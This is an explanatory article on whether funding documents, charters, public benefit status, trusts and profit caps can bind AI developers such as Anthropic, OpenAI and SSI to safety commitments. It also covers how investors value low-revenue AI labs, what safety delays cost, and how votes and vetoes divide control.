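# Whether investment contracts can bind AI developers to safety or mission commitments

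## What an investment contract is and how it could bind a developer

An investment contract is an agreement in which someone gives a company money in return for a stake in it, usually shares. (American courts also use the phrase in a technical sense, to decide what counts as a security.) When a private company raises money, the agreement consists of several documents that set the share price, divide the votes and board seats, and determine who gets paid first if the company fails or is sold. Some developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, have also tried to use these documents to bind themselves to a commitment to safety or the public good, though whether that can work is disputed.

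The question arises because developers say their technology could be catastrophic, yet raise the money to build it from investors who expect a return. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to society" from advanced AI in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. According to a Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it also told buyers that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", its name for developing AI for the benefit of humanity. The public offering and a private placement with six technology companies still raised $107.3 billion, at a price that valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including options and convertible securities, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI, the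 developer of ChatGPT, was still raising money privately at the time, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Investors attach conditions to sums like these. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar who examined Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, argues that investors are unlikely to fund AI companies without getting rights to influence their strategy. A developer that wants a binding safety commitment therefore has to write it into the contracts that give investors these rights, or structure it around those contracts.

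### The documents of a funding round

If a developer sells a fifth of itself to a group of investors for $100 million, its lawyers will probably start from the model documents of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of American venture investors. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) calls these documents the industry benchmark. A developer that raises billions from Amazon or Google will presumably negotiate very different terms, but it still needs documents that serve the same purposes.

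The round opens with a term sheet, a summary of the deal that the company and its lead investor sign. Under NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020), the only binding obligations are to keep the terms confidential and not to seek rival offers for an agreed number of days. Some courts go a little further. In SIGA v. PharmAthene (2013), which the NVCA document cites, the Delaware Supreme Court enforced an agreement to negotiate in good faith along the lines of a term sheet, even though nobody had signed the sheet and every page carried the footer "Non Binding Terms". That is only a duty to negotiate, so a safety promise that gets no further than the term sheet has very little legal force, and the confidentiality clause keeps the public from reading it.

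Investors buy their shares through a share purchase agreement, which they and the company sign. The agreement sets the price and number of shares and contains the company's representations, which are statements of fact about its finances and operations, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *What are the NVCA Model Legal Documents?*. Because representations describe the company as it stands when the sale closes, they do not govern what it does afterward.

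Before the sale can close, the company must file a new charter, the certificate of incorporation that creates the investors' shares and sets out their rights. Investors sign the other documents in the set as contracts, but the directors propose the charter, the existing shareholders vote on it, and an officer files it with the state. It then governs the rights of every shareholder, including those who voted no and those who buy in later. It is also the only NVCA document that goes to a government agency, as Gesmer Updegrove's *NVCA FORMS* notes, so anyone can obtain a copy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the governance of AI companies, got Anthropic's charters from the State of Delaware, and Simon Willison (2026) compared them. The 2021 charter commits Anthropic to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024, when Anthropic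 was still a private company, has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

Several other agreements apply after the shares are sold. In the investors' rights agreement, the company promises its larger investors regular accounts and budgets, and a chance to buy their proportionate share of any later issue. In the voting agreement, the company and its main shareholders agree in advance whom they will elect to the board. The NVCA form of the voting agreement can also contain a drag-along clause, which obliges shareholders to vote for a sale of the company once an agreed majority has approved it. Under such a clause, an investor who bought shares to protect the company's mission could have to vote to sell the company to a buyer who does not share that mission. A right of first refusal and co-sale agreement lets the company and its investors buy shares that founders and large employee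 shareholders want to sell, or lets the investors sell their own shares alongside them.

The last type of contract is the side letter, which the company signs with a single investor. The standard example is the management rights letter, which gives that investor access to managers and information. Dallas Mosier, a lawyer, notes that people often just call it a side letter. A side letter can contain almost any promise that matters to one investor but not the others, so it is the natural place for an unusual safety commitment.

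While a company is private, the public can normally read its charter but not its other deal documents. Once it sells shares to the public, American securities rules require it to publicly file its material contracts, though it may black out some passages. This is why much of what outsiders now know about Anthropic's terms dates from the autumn of 2026.

### Shares, directors and what directors owe

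Founders and employees usually hold common stock. Each share carries a vote and an equal part of whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Investors in private rounds buy preferred stock. Its best-known privilege is the liquidation preference, the right to be paid before common shareholders when the company is sold or wound up. Suppose the investors above hold the simplest kind, a preference equal to the $100 million they paid. If the developer sells for $200 million, they take their $100 million back, since a fifth of the price would be only $40 million. If it sells for $1 billion, they convert their shares into common stock and take a fifth, or $200 million. A more generous version, participating preferred stock, gives them both their $100 million and a fifth of the remainder, which comes to $120 million in the first case and $280 million in the second.

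Preferred stock also lets its holders elect their own directors, and the charter usually gives them protective provisions, which are vetoes over listed decisions such as selling the company or amending the charter. These powers end when the preferred stock converts to common stock. In the NVCA form, that happens automatically when the company completes a large enough public offering, or earlier if an agreed majority of the preferred holders consents. A mission term that existed only in the preferred stock would end then too. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a different design at Anthropic, which went public with the special voting powers of its founders and its mission trust in separate classes of common stock.

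Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. In an ordinary Delaware company, the prevailing norm is that these duties put shareholders' returns first when safety and profit conflict, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. They add that the norm is less strict than it sounds. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on good information, and a board that delays a risky model can usually argue that a disaster would hurt shareholders too. That argument is harder to make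 when the delay plainly loses money and the harm would fall on strangers.

Directors have a different duty in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code (2021) defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, as is OpenAI's operating company since its 2025 restructuring. According to a Practical Law practice note (2020), the public benefit has no priority over the other interests. After weighing all three, a board may choose safety over profit, or profit over safety, without breaching its duty. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit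 Corporation* observes that a PBC follows ordinary corporate law in most other respects, so shareholders still elect its directors unless the charter provides otherwise. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company could use the public benefit as a pretext and that the PBC rules would do little to stop it.

Control by a nonprofit goes further, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to private individuals. When a nonprofit's board controls a business, the people who make the final decisions have a duty to the mission. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains that OpenAI's directors were in this position in 2023 and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Such boards are hard to hold accountable, since they typically choose their own successors and no shareholder can sue them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that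 studies of foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark, generally find that they do about as well financially as comparable firms, so the evidence mostly does not support the concern that companies under this kind of control drift or stagnate. There is less evidence on whether they also do more good.

### Three ways to bind a developer

A contract could hold a developer to its mission by governing its conduct, changing who decides, or changing who profits. A developer could, for instance, promise its investors not to release a model until an outside evaluator has tested it. Anthropic changed who decides by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, a single share that carries the power to elect four of its seven directors. OpenAI changed who profits in 2019 by capping its investors' returns at $100 for every $1 invested and assigning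 anything above that to its nonprofit, but it removed the cap in 2025, as the blogger jeanne-s (2026) recounts.

Tallarita doubts that promises about conduct can constrain a developer much. A careful investor could write a contract that forbids particular transactions, such as selling assets to for-profit firms or granting stock options to executives. But no contract can specify which chief executive to hire, when to fire her, or how to weigh business against social need in a situation nobody foresaw. A developer restricted tightly enough to cover such cases could not compete, he argues, and a court might refuse to uphold the restrictions. So the outcome depends on who sits on the board. This argument seems right about a contract that tries to cover everything, but it is less convincing about one narrow promise, such as a test before release, which leaves the board free on all other matters.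 Investors could also make funding depend on that promise. Since October 2025, according to the law firm Farrell Fritz, the NVCA's purchase agreement has included wording for tranches, installments that investors pay only if the company reaches agreed milestones. A milestone could be a safety evaluation as easily as a sales target.

Changing who decides is attractive because it requires no such foresight. The people in charge can respond to events as they happen. McDonnell and Rozenshtein favor this approach over the PBC form because it settles who holds power over decisions and who picks those people. But everything then depends on the judgment and courage of a few people, which the contract cannot provide.

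A cap on profits limits an investor's incentive to take risks, because an investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further risk. Until then, the incentive to press for growth is intact, and returns can grow a great deal before they reach a cap of one hundred times the investment.

Real arrangements can combine promises of conduct with changes in who decides. DeepMind, the British developer, joined Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced work. That condition was a promise of conduct, specifically a promise to change who decides.

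These arrangements differ from a policy that the company may rewrite alone. Developers publish safety frameworks and statements of principle, whose names can mislead. OpenAI's published "Charter" commits it to the safe development of powerful AI, but it is a statement of principles, not a charter in the legal sense, which is a certificate of incorporation. Publishing such a document does not by itself give outsiders a contractual right to enforce it. A policy may still matter because breaking it could damage the company's reputation and the loyalty of its staff. An investor can also try to make the policy binding by having the company promise in a contract to follow it. But unless the contract specifies which version applies, the company can change what it promised by changing the policy.

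### Five tests for any commitment

Five questions help to judge how firmly a given term binds.

1. Is the promise definite? Investors' financial terms generally are. If a company later sells shares more cheaply, the NVCA form lowers the price at which preferred stock converts into common by a formula: CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) / (A + C). Here CP1 and CP2 are the old and new conversion prices, A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number that the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number actually sold. With 10 million shares, an old price of $10 and a sale of 5 million shares at $8, the new price is $10 × 14/15, or about $9.33. Nobody has to debate what the clause means. "The long term benefit of humanity" is at the other extreme. The drafters of NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* have a low opinion of broad language even in financial matters: they left out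 a general clause against impairing investors' rights, calling it a "vague catchall", and remarked that Delaware courts read such clauses narrowly.

2. Can anyone see a breach? The standard information rights cover accounts, budgets and lists of shareholders. They do not mention safety tests, so an investor who wants those results must bargain for them. Tallarita observes that Musk, in suing OpenAI, had to work from the little that was public and guess the rest.

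3. Who may enforce it? The parties to a contract ordinarily can, and the public ordinarily cannot. The remedy matters as much as the right. If a company ignores a protective provision in its charter, the law treats the act as void from the beginning, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, whereas a broken promise in a side letter may lead only to damages. Enforcing a nonprofit's duties typically falls to state attorneys general, whom Tallarita describes as too busy and understaffed to police them. Only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over a PBC's balancing.

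4. Who may change or waive it? The signatories to a contract can usually amend it, and the NVCA forms often let a set majority of the preferred holders decide for all of them. A safety promise that runs only to investors is therefore one that investors can give up, perhaps in exchange for better financial terms. Their vetoes can also work against a mission: Holloway's *Raising Venture Capital* warns founders that the usual veto over charter changes extends to a later conversion into a benefit company.

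5. What does keeping it cost? A promise that costs nothing to keep tells an observer little about whether it would hold under strain. In its prospectus Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at the expense of near-term shareholder value. It has also committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, by The Tech Portal's account. If it held back a model for safety's sake, most of those bills would presumably still fall due.

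## How investors price AI developers with little revenue

The last of the five tests is what a commitment costs to keep, and for investors that depends on how they priced the developer. Analysts can value an established company from its profits. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving his post as OpenAI's chief scientist, has neither profits nor sales, yet investors valued it at $32 billion. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the data company PitchBook, lists SSI's valuation as "Infinity" times its yearly revenue. People who buy shares in such a company are paying for a small chance of an enormous success. A promise to move more slowly or test more thoroughly can change the likelihood and timing of that success, and therefore the price.

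### What a headline valuation measures

The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree a company is worth before an investment, and the post-money valuation includes the new money. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported a valuation of $40 billion or more "before the investment" for Thinking Machines Lab, a developer led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. If investors put in $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation is $45 billion and they own 11.1 percent. If $40 billion were the post-money valuation, the same money would buy 12.5 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's last private round valued the company at $965 billion "including the investment", so the $65 billion raised bought about 6.7 percent of it.

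Both figures come from the negotiated price of a single share:

post-money valuation = price of one new share × all shares after the investment

pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money

The share count includes options and convertible securities. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) gives the example of Square, a payments company that sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. The press reported Square's value as $6 billion, which is $15.46 times its 388 million shares, counting some options it had not yet granted. But the new investors had bought only 2.5 percent of the shares and had not offered $15.46 for the rest. Thirteen months later, Square went public at $9 a share.

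### A formula for a long shot

An investor who is bargaining over a share price needs some idea of the most it is worth paying. For a company with no revenue, a simple calculation is:

value today = probability of success × value on success × share kept after dilution ÷ (1 + r)^years

Here r is the yearly return that the investor requires. The share kept after dilution is the fraction of the original stake that remains once the company has issued more shares to later investors and employees. Take a developer with a 10 percent chance of being worth $600 billion in six years. The investor expects to keep half of the original stake and wants 15 percent a year:

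0.10 × $600 billion × 0.50 ÷ 1.15^6 = $30 billion ÷ 2.313 ≈ $13 billion

So $13 billion is the highest post-money valuation at which this investor can expect to earn 15 percent. At that price $1 billion buys 7.7 percent of the company, which later rounds dilute to just under 3.9 percent, worth about $23 billion if the developer succeeds. A one-in-ten chance of $23 billion is worth $2.3 billion on average, and $1 billion growing at 15 percent for six years comes to the same amount. (OpenAI's old profit cap of 100 times the investment would not have affected this investor, whose success pays 23 times.)

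The required return should not include the risk of failure, because the probability already accounts for it. Some investors leave out the probability and require a much higher return instead. In this example, requiring 69 percent a year from the successful case gives the same $13 billion.

Nobody can observe these inputs in advance, and small disagreements about them produce large differences in price. An investor could justify SSI's $32 billion valuation by assuming a 25 percent chance of success and leaving the other inputs unchanged. The investor could also keep the chance at 10 percent and assume that success is worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation at its public offering in November 2026. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a high valuation about which of these assumptions investors hold.

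### The price of a delay

Suppose the same developer promises not to release its most capable model until outside evaluators approve it, and this delays success by two years. The investor now divides by 1.15^8, or 3.059, and the value falls from $13 billion to about $9.8 billion. To make up for the delay, the commitment would have to raise the chance of success from 10 percent to about 13.2 percent.

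Careful testing could prevent an accident that would bring lawsuits or a ban, and it could attract cautious customers, or researchers who would not otherwise join. An investor who cares only about returns must judge whether these benefits are worth 3.2 percentage points.

When a safety or mission commitment lowers a developer's valuation, the loss can fall on its existing owners rather than on new investors. A developer that needs $1 billion sells 7.7 percent of itself at a valuation of $13 billion, but 10.2 percent at $9.8 billion. An investor who knows about the commitment before buying pays the lower price and still expects 15 percent a year, while the founders, employees and earlier investors give up a larger part of the company. If the developer makes the commitment after the round has closed, the investors who paid the higher price share the loss, so they have a reason to resist it.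 This is a financial argument for writing commitments into the earliest contracts.

The cost also depends on the length of the delay. Three months of testing would lower the value by only 3.4 percent, which a rise in the chance of success from 10 to 10.4 percent would offset. For a two-year delay, an investor who requires a return of 30 percent a year would want the chance to rise from 10 to 16.9 percent. At a required return of 15 percent a year, the same delay calls for a chance about a third higher. That is a rise of 3.2 points for a developer that starts at 10 percent, but 19 points for one that starts at 60 percent. If the chance is already above about 76 percent, no improvement can make up for the delay. On this calculation, a long delay becomes harder to justify as a developer approaches success, which is probably also when its models are most dangerous.

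The formula leaves out several things that matter to a decision about safety. It assumes that success is worth $600 billion however long the developer waits, but a rival might overtake the developer in the meantime. If the delay reduced the value of success to $400 billion, today's value would be $6.5 billion, and the chance of success would have to reach almost 20 percent to restore the original price. A delay that bound every developer would reduce the value of success less, or not at all. This may help explain Anthropic's position, which the blogger thezvi found in its prospectus, that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the whole industry did.

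Waiting also costs money. If the developer must sell more shares to pay its staff for two extra years, and the investor ends up with 45 percent of the original stake instead of half, the value falls to $8.8 billion. But the investor may learn during those two years whether the technology works, which would help it decide whether to invest more.

The largest omission is harm to people outside the company. Shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than they invested, so a failure counts as zero whether the developer closes quietly or causes a disaster. Suppose the two-year delay, which costs shareholders about $3.2 billion, cuts the risk of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. That spares the public $10 billion of expected harm, but the investor's calculation includes only the $3.2 billion unless the company would have had to pay for the damage. Thezvi similarly argues that an investor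 choosing between Anthropic's bonds and its shares can ignore the possibility that AI kills everyone, because both would then perform identically. An investor with money spread across the whole economy could also lose from a wide disaster, but that loss would not appear in the valuation of one developer.

### Why shares of one company have different values

Multiplying one share price by the number of shares gives a company's correct value only if all the shares are alike, and in a private company they usually are not. A preferred share is worth more than a common one whenever there is a real chance that the company will sell for a disappointing price, because the preferred share has a liquidation preference.

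Gornall and Strebulaev measured the difference for a hypothetical company that raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, having raised $50 million earlier. If the new investors get only the standard right to their money back, the company is really worth $771 million on their model, so the headline is 30 percent too high. The gap widens as the new investors get better terms:

| Terms of the newest shares | Headline above modeled value |
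|---|---|
| Money back once in a sale | 30% |
| 1.25 times the money back | 42% |
| Twice the money back | 94% |
| Repayment before all other shareholders | 36% |
| Money back plus a share of the rest, without limit | 53% |
| No loss in a public offering | 56% |
| At least a 25% gain in a public offering | 75% |

Investors will pay more for a share with these protections, and the usual valuation formula applies that higher price even to the shares that lack them. A company can therefore raise its headline valuation by offering investors better terms, without becoming more valuable.

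The protections also give shareholders different interests in a sale. SSI has reportedly raised about $8 billion. If all of it carries a simple preference and a larger company buys SSI for that amount, the investors recover their money and the founders and staff receive nothing for their common shares. Investors might accept such an offer from a buyer with no interest in SSI's mission, while the founders would have a strong reason to reject it and keep the company going.

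Staged payments can also give investors better terms than the reported valuation suggests. Suppose investors promise $1 billion at the $13 billion valuation, half now and half if a prototype passes a test, and everyone gives it a 60 percent chance of passing. If the company cannot succeed without passing, a pass raises its chance of success from 10 to 16.7 percent and its value to about $21.6 billion, ignoring the time elapsed. The investors then buy their remaining shares at the old price, 40 percent below their current value. If the prototype fails, they keep the second $500 million. A news report would give the same valuation if the investors had paid everything at once.

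A convertible note is a loan that later converts into shares, which lets the investor and the developer put off agreeing on a share price. The note commonly converts at a discount to the share price in the next funding round, or at a price no higher than an agreed ceiling. With a 20 percent discount, a $1 billion note converts into shares worth $1.25 billion at that round's price. Until the note converts, its holder is a creditor whose claim ranks ahead of every shareholder's.

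Amazon has combined several of these instruments at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Amazon's filings show that it bought $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, which were converting into nonvoting preferred shares. The filings also describe a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing, and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. A single valuation cannot show what each of these rights is worth.

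### Gornall and Strebulaev's study of unicorns

Gornall and Strebulaev studied American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, to find out how far those valuations exceed the companies' real values. Of more than 400 candidates, 156 were American, had been founded after 1994 and had raised venture capital at such a valuation after 2004. They dropped 21 whose charters were missing or lacked essential information. With three lawyers and three law students, they extracted the financial terms from the charters of the other 135.

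Their method works backward from the price of the latest round. They assume that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares. For each possible value of the company at its sale or public offering, they calculate from the charter what every class of shares would receive. Then they find the value of the company today that satisfies

I = E[e^(−gT) × f(X(T))]

where I is the sum invested, T is the time of the sale or offering, X(T) is the company's value at that time, f is the newest investors' payout and g is the risk-free interest rate. E is an average over all outcomes, using the adjusted probabilities that are standard in pricing options. The model gives the company's value a volatility of 90 percent a year, which is very high, and an average of four years until exit.

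In the 2019 version of the paper, Gornall and Strebulaev find that headline valuations exceed modeled values by 48 percent on average, and by more than 100 percent at 14 companies. The price of the most recently issued shares overstates the value of common shares by 56 percent. Gornall and Strebulaev value 65 of the 135 companies at less than $1 billion.

Square's public offering shows the effect these protections can have. The 2017 working paper valued the company at $2.2 billion when its headline valuation was $6 billion. The offering price implied a value of $2.66 billion before the new money, much closer to the paper's estimate. Because that price was below the $18.56 a share that Square had guaranteed its newest investors in an offering, the company gave them another $93 million worth of shares.

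A company can report a higher valuation while losing value. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after failed rocket launches, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36 percent above its previous one. It promised the new investors that if the company were sold, they would get twice their money back before anyone else was paid. Using their model, Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that SpaceX's value had fallen by 67 percent. They do not accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since it may have needed to offer those terms to raise money that year.

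The size of the gap depends on the model's assumptions. The median in the working paper is 37 percent, but it drops to 23 percent if companies always choose the kind of exit that favors common shareholders, and rises to 48 percent if every company worth more than $1 billion goes public. "Fair value" here means the value consistent with what the latest investors paid, so if they overpaid out of enthusiasm, the modeled value is too high as well. The charters also omit side letters, though lawyers told the researchers that those were unlikely to contain the strongest protections.

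The study predates the current boom, and its average should not be applied to AI developers without adjustment. When investors buy a large part of a company, the headline valuation can differ less from the company's actual value. In the hypothetical example, the gap shrinks from 30 to 14 percent if they invest $400 million instead of $100 million. Several young developers have sold a sixth or more of the company in a single round. But an outsider still needs the charter to know what the investors got in return.

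### Rounds without much revenue, 2025–2026

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", new companies that put research ahead of immediate sales. They raised $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product.

SSI is the most extreme case. It raised $1 billion within four months of its founding and was valued at $5 billion in September 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the venture firm Greenoaks led a second round of about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion. SSI had about 20 employees, so this was about $1.5 billion per employee, and it had said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов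 долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* puts the valuation in April 2025 at $32 billion. The two figures could be the pre-money and post-money valuations of the same round, although neither report describes them that way.

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia also invested in SSI. Safe Superintelligence and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) did not disclose the sum, but Singh reports that The Economist put it at $5 billion. According to the announcement, the investment came with access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computers, enough to increase SSI's computing power tenfold, and Nvidia had "rare access" to SSI's research before it invested. So at least one investor could examine evidence about SSI's chance of success that the public cannot see.

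SSI's history is some evidence that investors will accept a long wait for revenue, since they bought shares in a company that had ruled out selling anything until it reached its final goal. Accepting that wait is different from accepting a delay for safety's sake, because SSI argued that having no products would keep it focused, which could bring success sooner.

Thinking Machines Lab has sold a tool called Tinker, which helps customers adapt existing models to their own uses. According to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*, the company began in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion five months later, before Tinker was a product. In March 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount in Thinking Machines, which agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new hardware.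 Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of data-center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, at least 25 times what Thinking Machines raised in 2025.

By September, Thinking Machines Lab was raising money again. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relays a report of talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. On November 9 the round was close to completion at $5 billion and a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, led by the venture firm Accel, according to a Russian news report, *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). An investor that sells chips may be willing to pay more for shares than a purely financial investor, because some of its money comes back as orders. If so, the price reflects those expected orders as well as the value of the shares.

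Newer companies have raised similar sums even faster. Flapping Airplanes, which started in late 2025, wants to train AI with less data and computing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that it raised $1 billion in October 2026 at four times its January valuation, in a round led by the venture firms Index and Lux. It had no product on sale. According to Ámbito's *Neolabs*, AMI Labs, the project of former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and Mirendil, which works on autonomous AI systems, raised $200 million in June.

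In December Discovery Loop, a 43-person company led by Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, closed a first funding round of $1.2 billion. UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* notes that the company is a public benefit corporation, like Thinking Machines. This legal form evidently did not deter investors, but it does not oblige directors to put safety first, so these rounds show little about how investors would price a binding promise to do so.

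### Anthropic's losses on paper

Anthropic's position differed from SSI's, even though Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments it had issued to raise money, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that can convert into 10 million shares, at a time when its shares are worth $100 each. If the share price rises to $300, the note is worth $3 billion. A company that carries the note at its current value must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nobody. Its reported losses therefore grow as its share price rises, until the note converts. The debt then disappears from its books, and the holder has shares instead.

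Other shareholders do give something up, because the noteholder gets $3 billion of shares for $1 billion. But the loss gives almost no indication of how fast the company is spending. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, a difference of only $9.4 billion. It had therefore kept most of the money, contrary to the impression left by Rolfes, who wrote in June, before the prospectus was public, that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion.

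The business itself was close to breaking even. The Tech Portal reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. At the end of September, the company's cash and short-term investments were almost twice the payments due on purchases and leases within twelve months. A developer in that position can disappoint investors for a while, unlike one that will run out of money next spring.

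Anthropic has enough revenue for analysts to use a more conventional method, which Rolfes applied to its $965 billion valuation. Requiring a 12 percent return and assuming 3 percent long-run growth, he calculated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (cash left after costs and investment) in 2030. If it kept 30 to 35 cents of each dollar of revenue, it would need yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, up from a rate of about $47 billion when he wrote. His central estimate of the company's value was lower, at $550 billion to $875 billion. These figures are still guesses about the future, but they can soon be checked against actual sales and margins, while SSI's investors may have to wait years for a comparable check.

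In November buyers were more optimistic than Rolfes. Anthropic had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, but it sold at $83 and increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or about $1.1 trillion without options and convertible securities. Shortly before public trading began, The Tech Portal reported that informal "gray market" prices implied an opening at $100 to $107, which is 20 to 29 percent above the offer price. So even for a company with large revenues and a published prospectus, the price set by the seller and its bankers differed greatly from what traders seemed ready to pay the next morning. Multiplying the share price by the number of shares is still more reliable here than it was in the private rounds, because on thezvi's reading of the share classes, Google's and Amazon's nonvoting shares differ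 from the public's only in their votes.

### Scarce founders and scarce capital

The side with more alternatives generally gets the price and terms it wants. Few people have led research at the highest level, and many funds want to back them, so these founders can hold out for a high price, light investor protections, or unusual rights such as extra votes. Sutskever raised $2 billion while keeping his research secret from almost everyone. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that Discovery Loop attracted more than 200 individual investors to a first round that the company described as oversubscribed.

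Gornall and Strebulaev's data suggest that companies in strong demand give investors fewer special rights. Uber gave its latest investors few, and its headline valuation was only 12 percent above the modeled value. Snap sold preferred shares with no liquidation preference. In 2008, when capital was scarce, SpaceX offered investors double their money back. Its headline valuation did not reflect this, which is a reason to look at terms as well as prices when judging who had more bargaining power.

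Bargaining power can shift quickly from AI developers to investors. In November 2026 OpenAI closed on $11 billion, out of a target of up to $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that it had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that enthusiasm for AI companies had cooled over the previous month. OpenAI had plenty of offers, but it was asking for more money than most investors could supply. As developers grow, they need fewer exceptional founders and far more computing, so the investors and suppliers who can pay for it gain influence. Thinking Machines may already have reached this stage. It lost several leading engineers to competitors in 2026, yet its valuation more than tripled, with Nvidia expected to provide much of the money.

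A founder with many competing offers can insist on a safety commitment and accept a somewhat lower valuation in exchange. In the worked example, the two-year delay cost existing shareholders an extra 2.5 percent of the company for each $1 billion raised, which founders in strong demand can afford. A developer that asks for the same commitment later, when it needs tens of billions of dollars for computers and only a handful of investors can provide that much, may find none willing to agree at a valuation it can accept.

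## How votes, board seats, vetoes and supply contracts divide control

An investor who pays $1 billion for 7.7 percent of a developer may get much more or much less than 7.7 percent of the control. Founders often want to raise money without giving up decisions, and investors often want to block a few decisions without running the company. In the funding documents, they can trade decision-making rights separately from the shares.

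### From shares to decisions

Suppose a developer's founders hold 60 million common shares and its investors hold 40 million preferred shares. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* gives each common share one vote, and preferred shares normally vote as if they had converted into common. The investors therefore have 40 percent of both the ownership and the votes. If the charter gives each founder's share ten votes, the founders have 600 million of 640 million votes, or 94 percent, while owning 60 percent of the company. The NVCA form allows for such classes, including a "Class F for founders".

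Since directors make most of the important decisions, the right to elect them can matter more than the overall vote. On a board of five, the charter might let the preferred shareholders elect two directors and the common shareholders two, with both groups agreeing on the fifth. The investors in this example would fill two seats with only 6 percent of the votes. The fifth director decides the outcome when the two pairs disagree, so a developer that wanted a mission guardian could reserve that seat for one.

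A Delaware charter can also give one director more votes than another. The press reported in 2025 that Mira Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines Lab outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. The company has not published the terms, but if it is a Delaware corporation, its charter, which is public, must contain them.

Investors who cannot outvote the founders rely on protective provisions, which let them veto certain decisions. According to Rutan's *Protective Provisions* (2026), these usually cover selling or closing the company, changing its charter, issuing shares that rank ahead of the investors' own, taking on large debts, paying dividends and enlarging the pool of employee options. If consent requires a majority of the preferred stock, holders of just over 20 million shares, a fifth of the company, can block any of these decisions. Built In warns founders that a lead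 investor sometimes insists that the majority include its own vote, which gives it a veto even if it holds much less. The usual list does not include releasing or delaying a model, so investors with these vetoes could stop a developer from selling itself or borrowing heavily for computers, but not from pausing.

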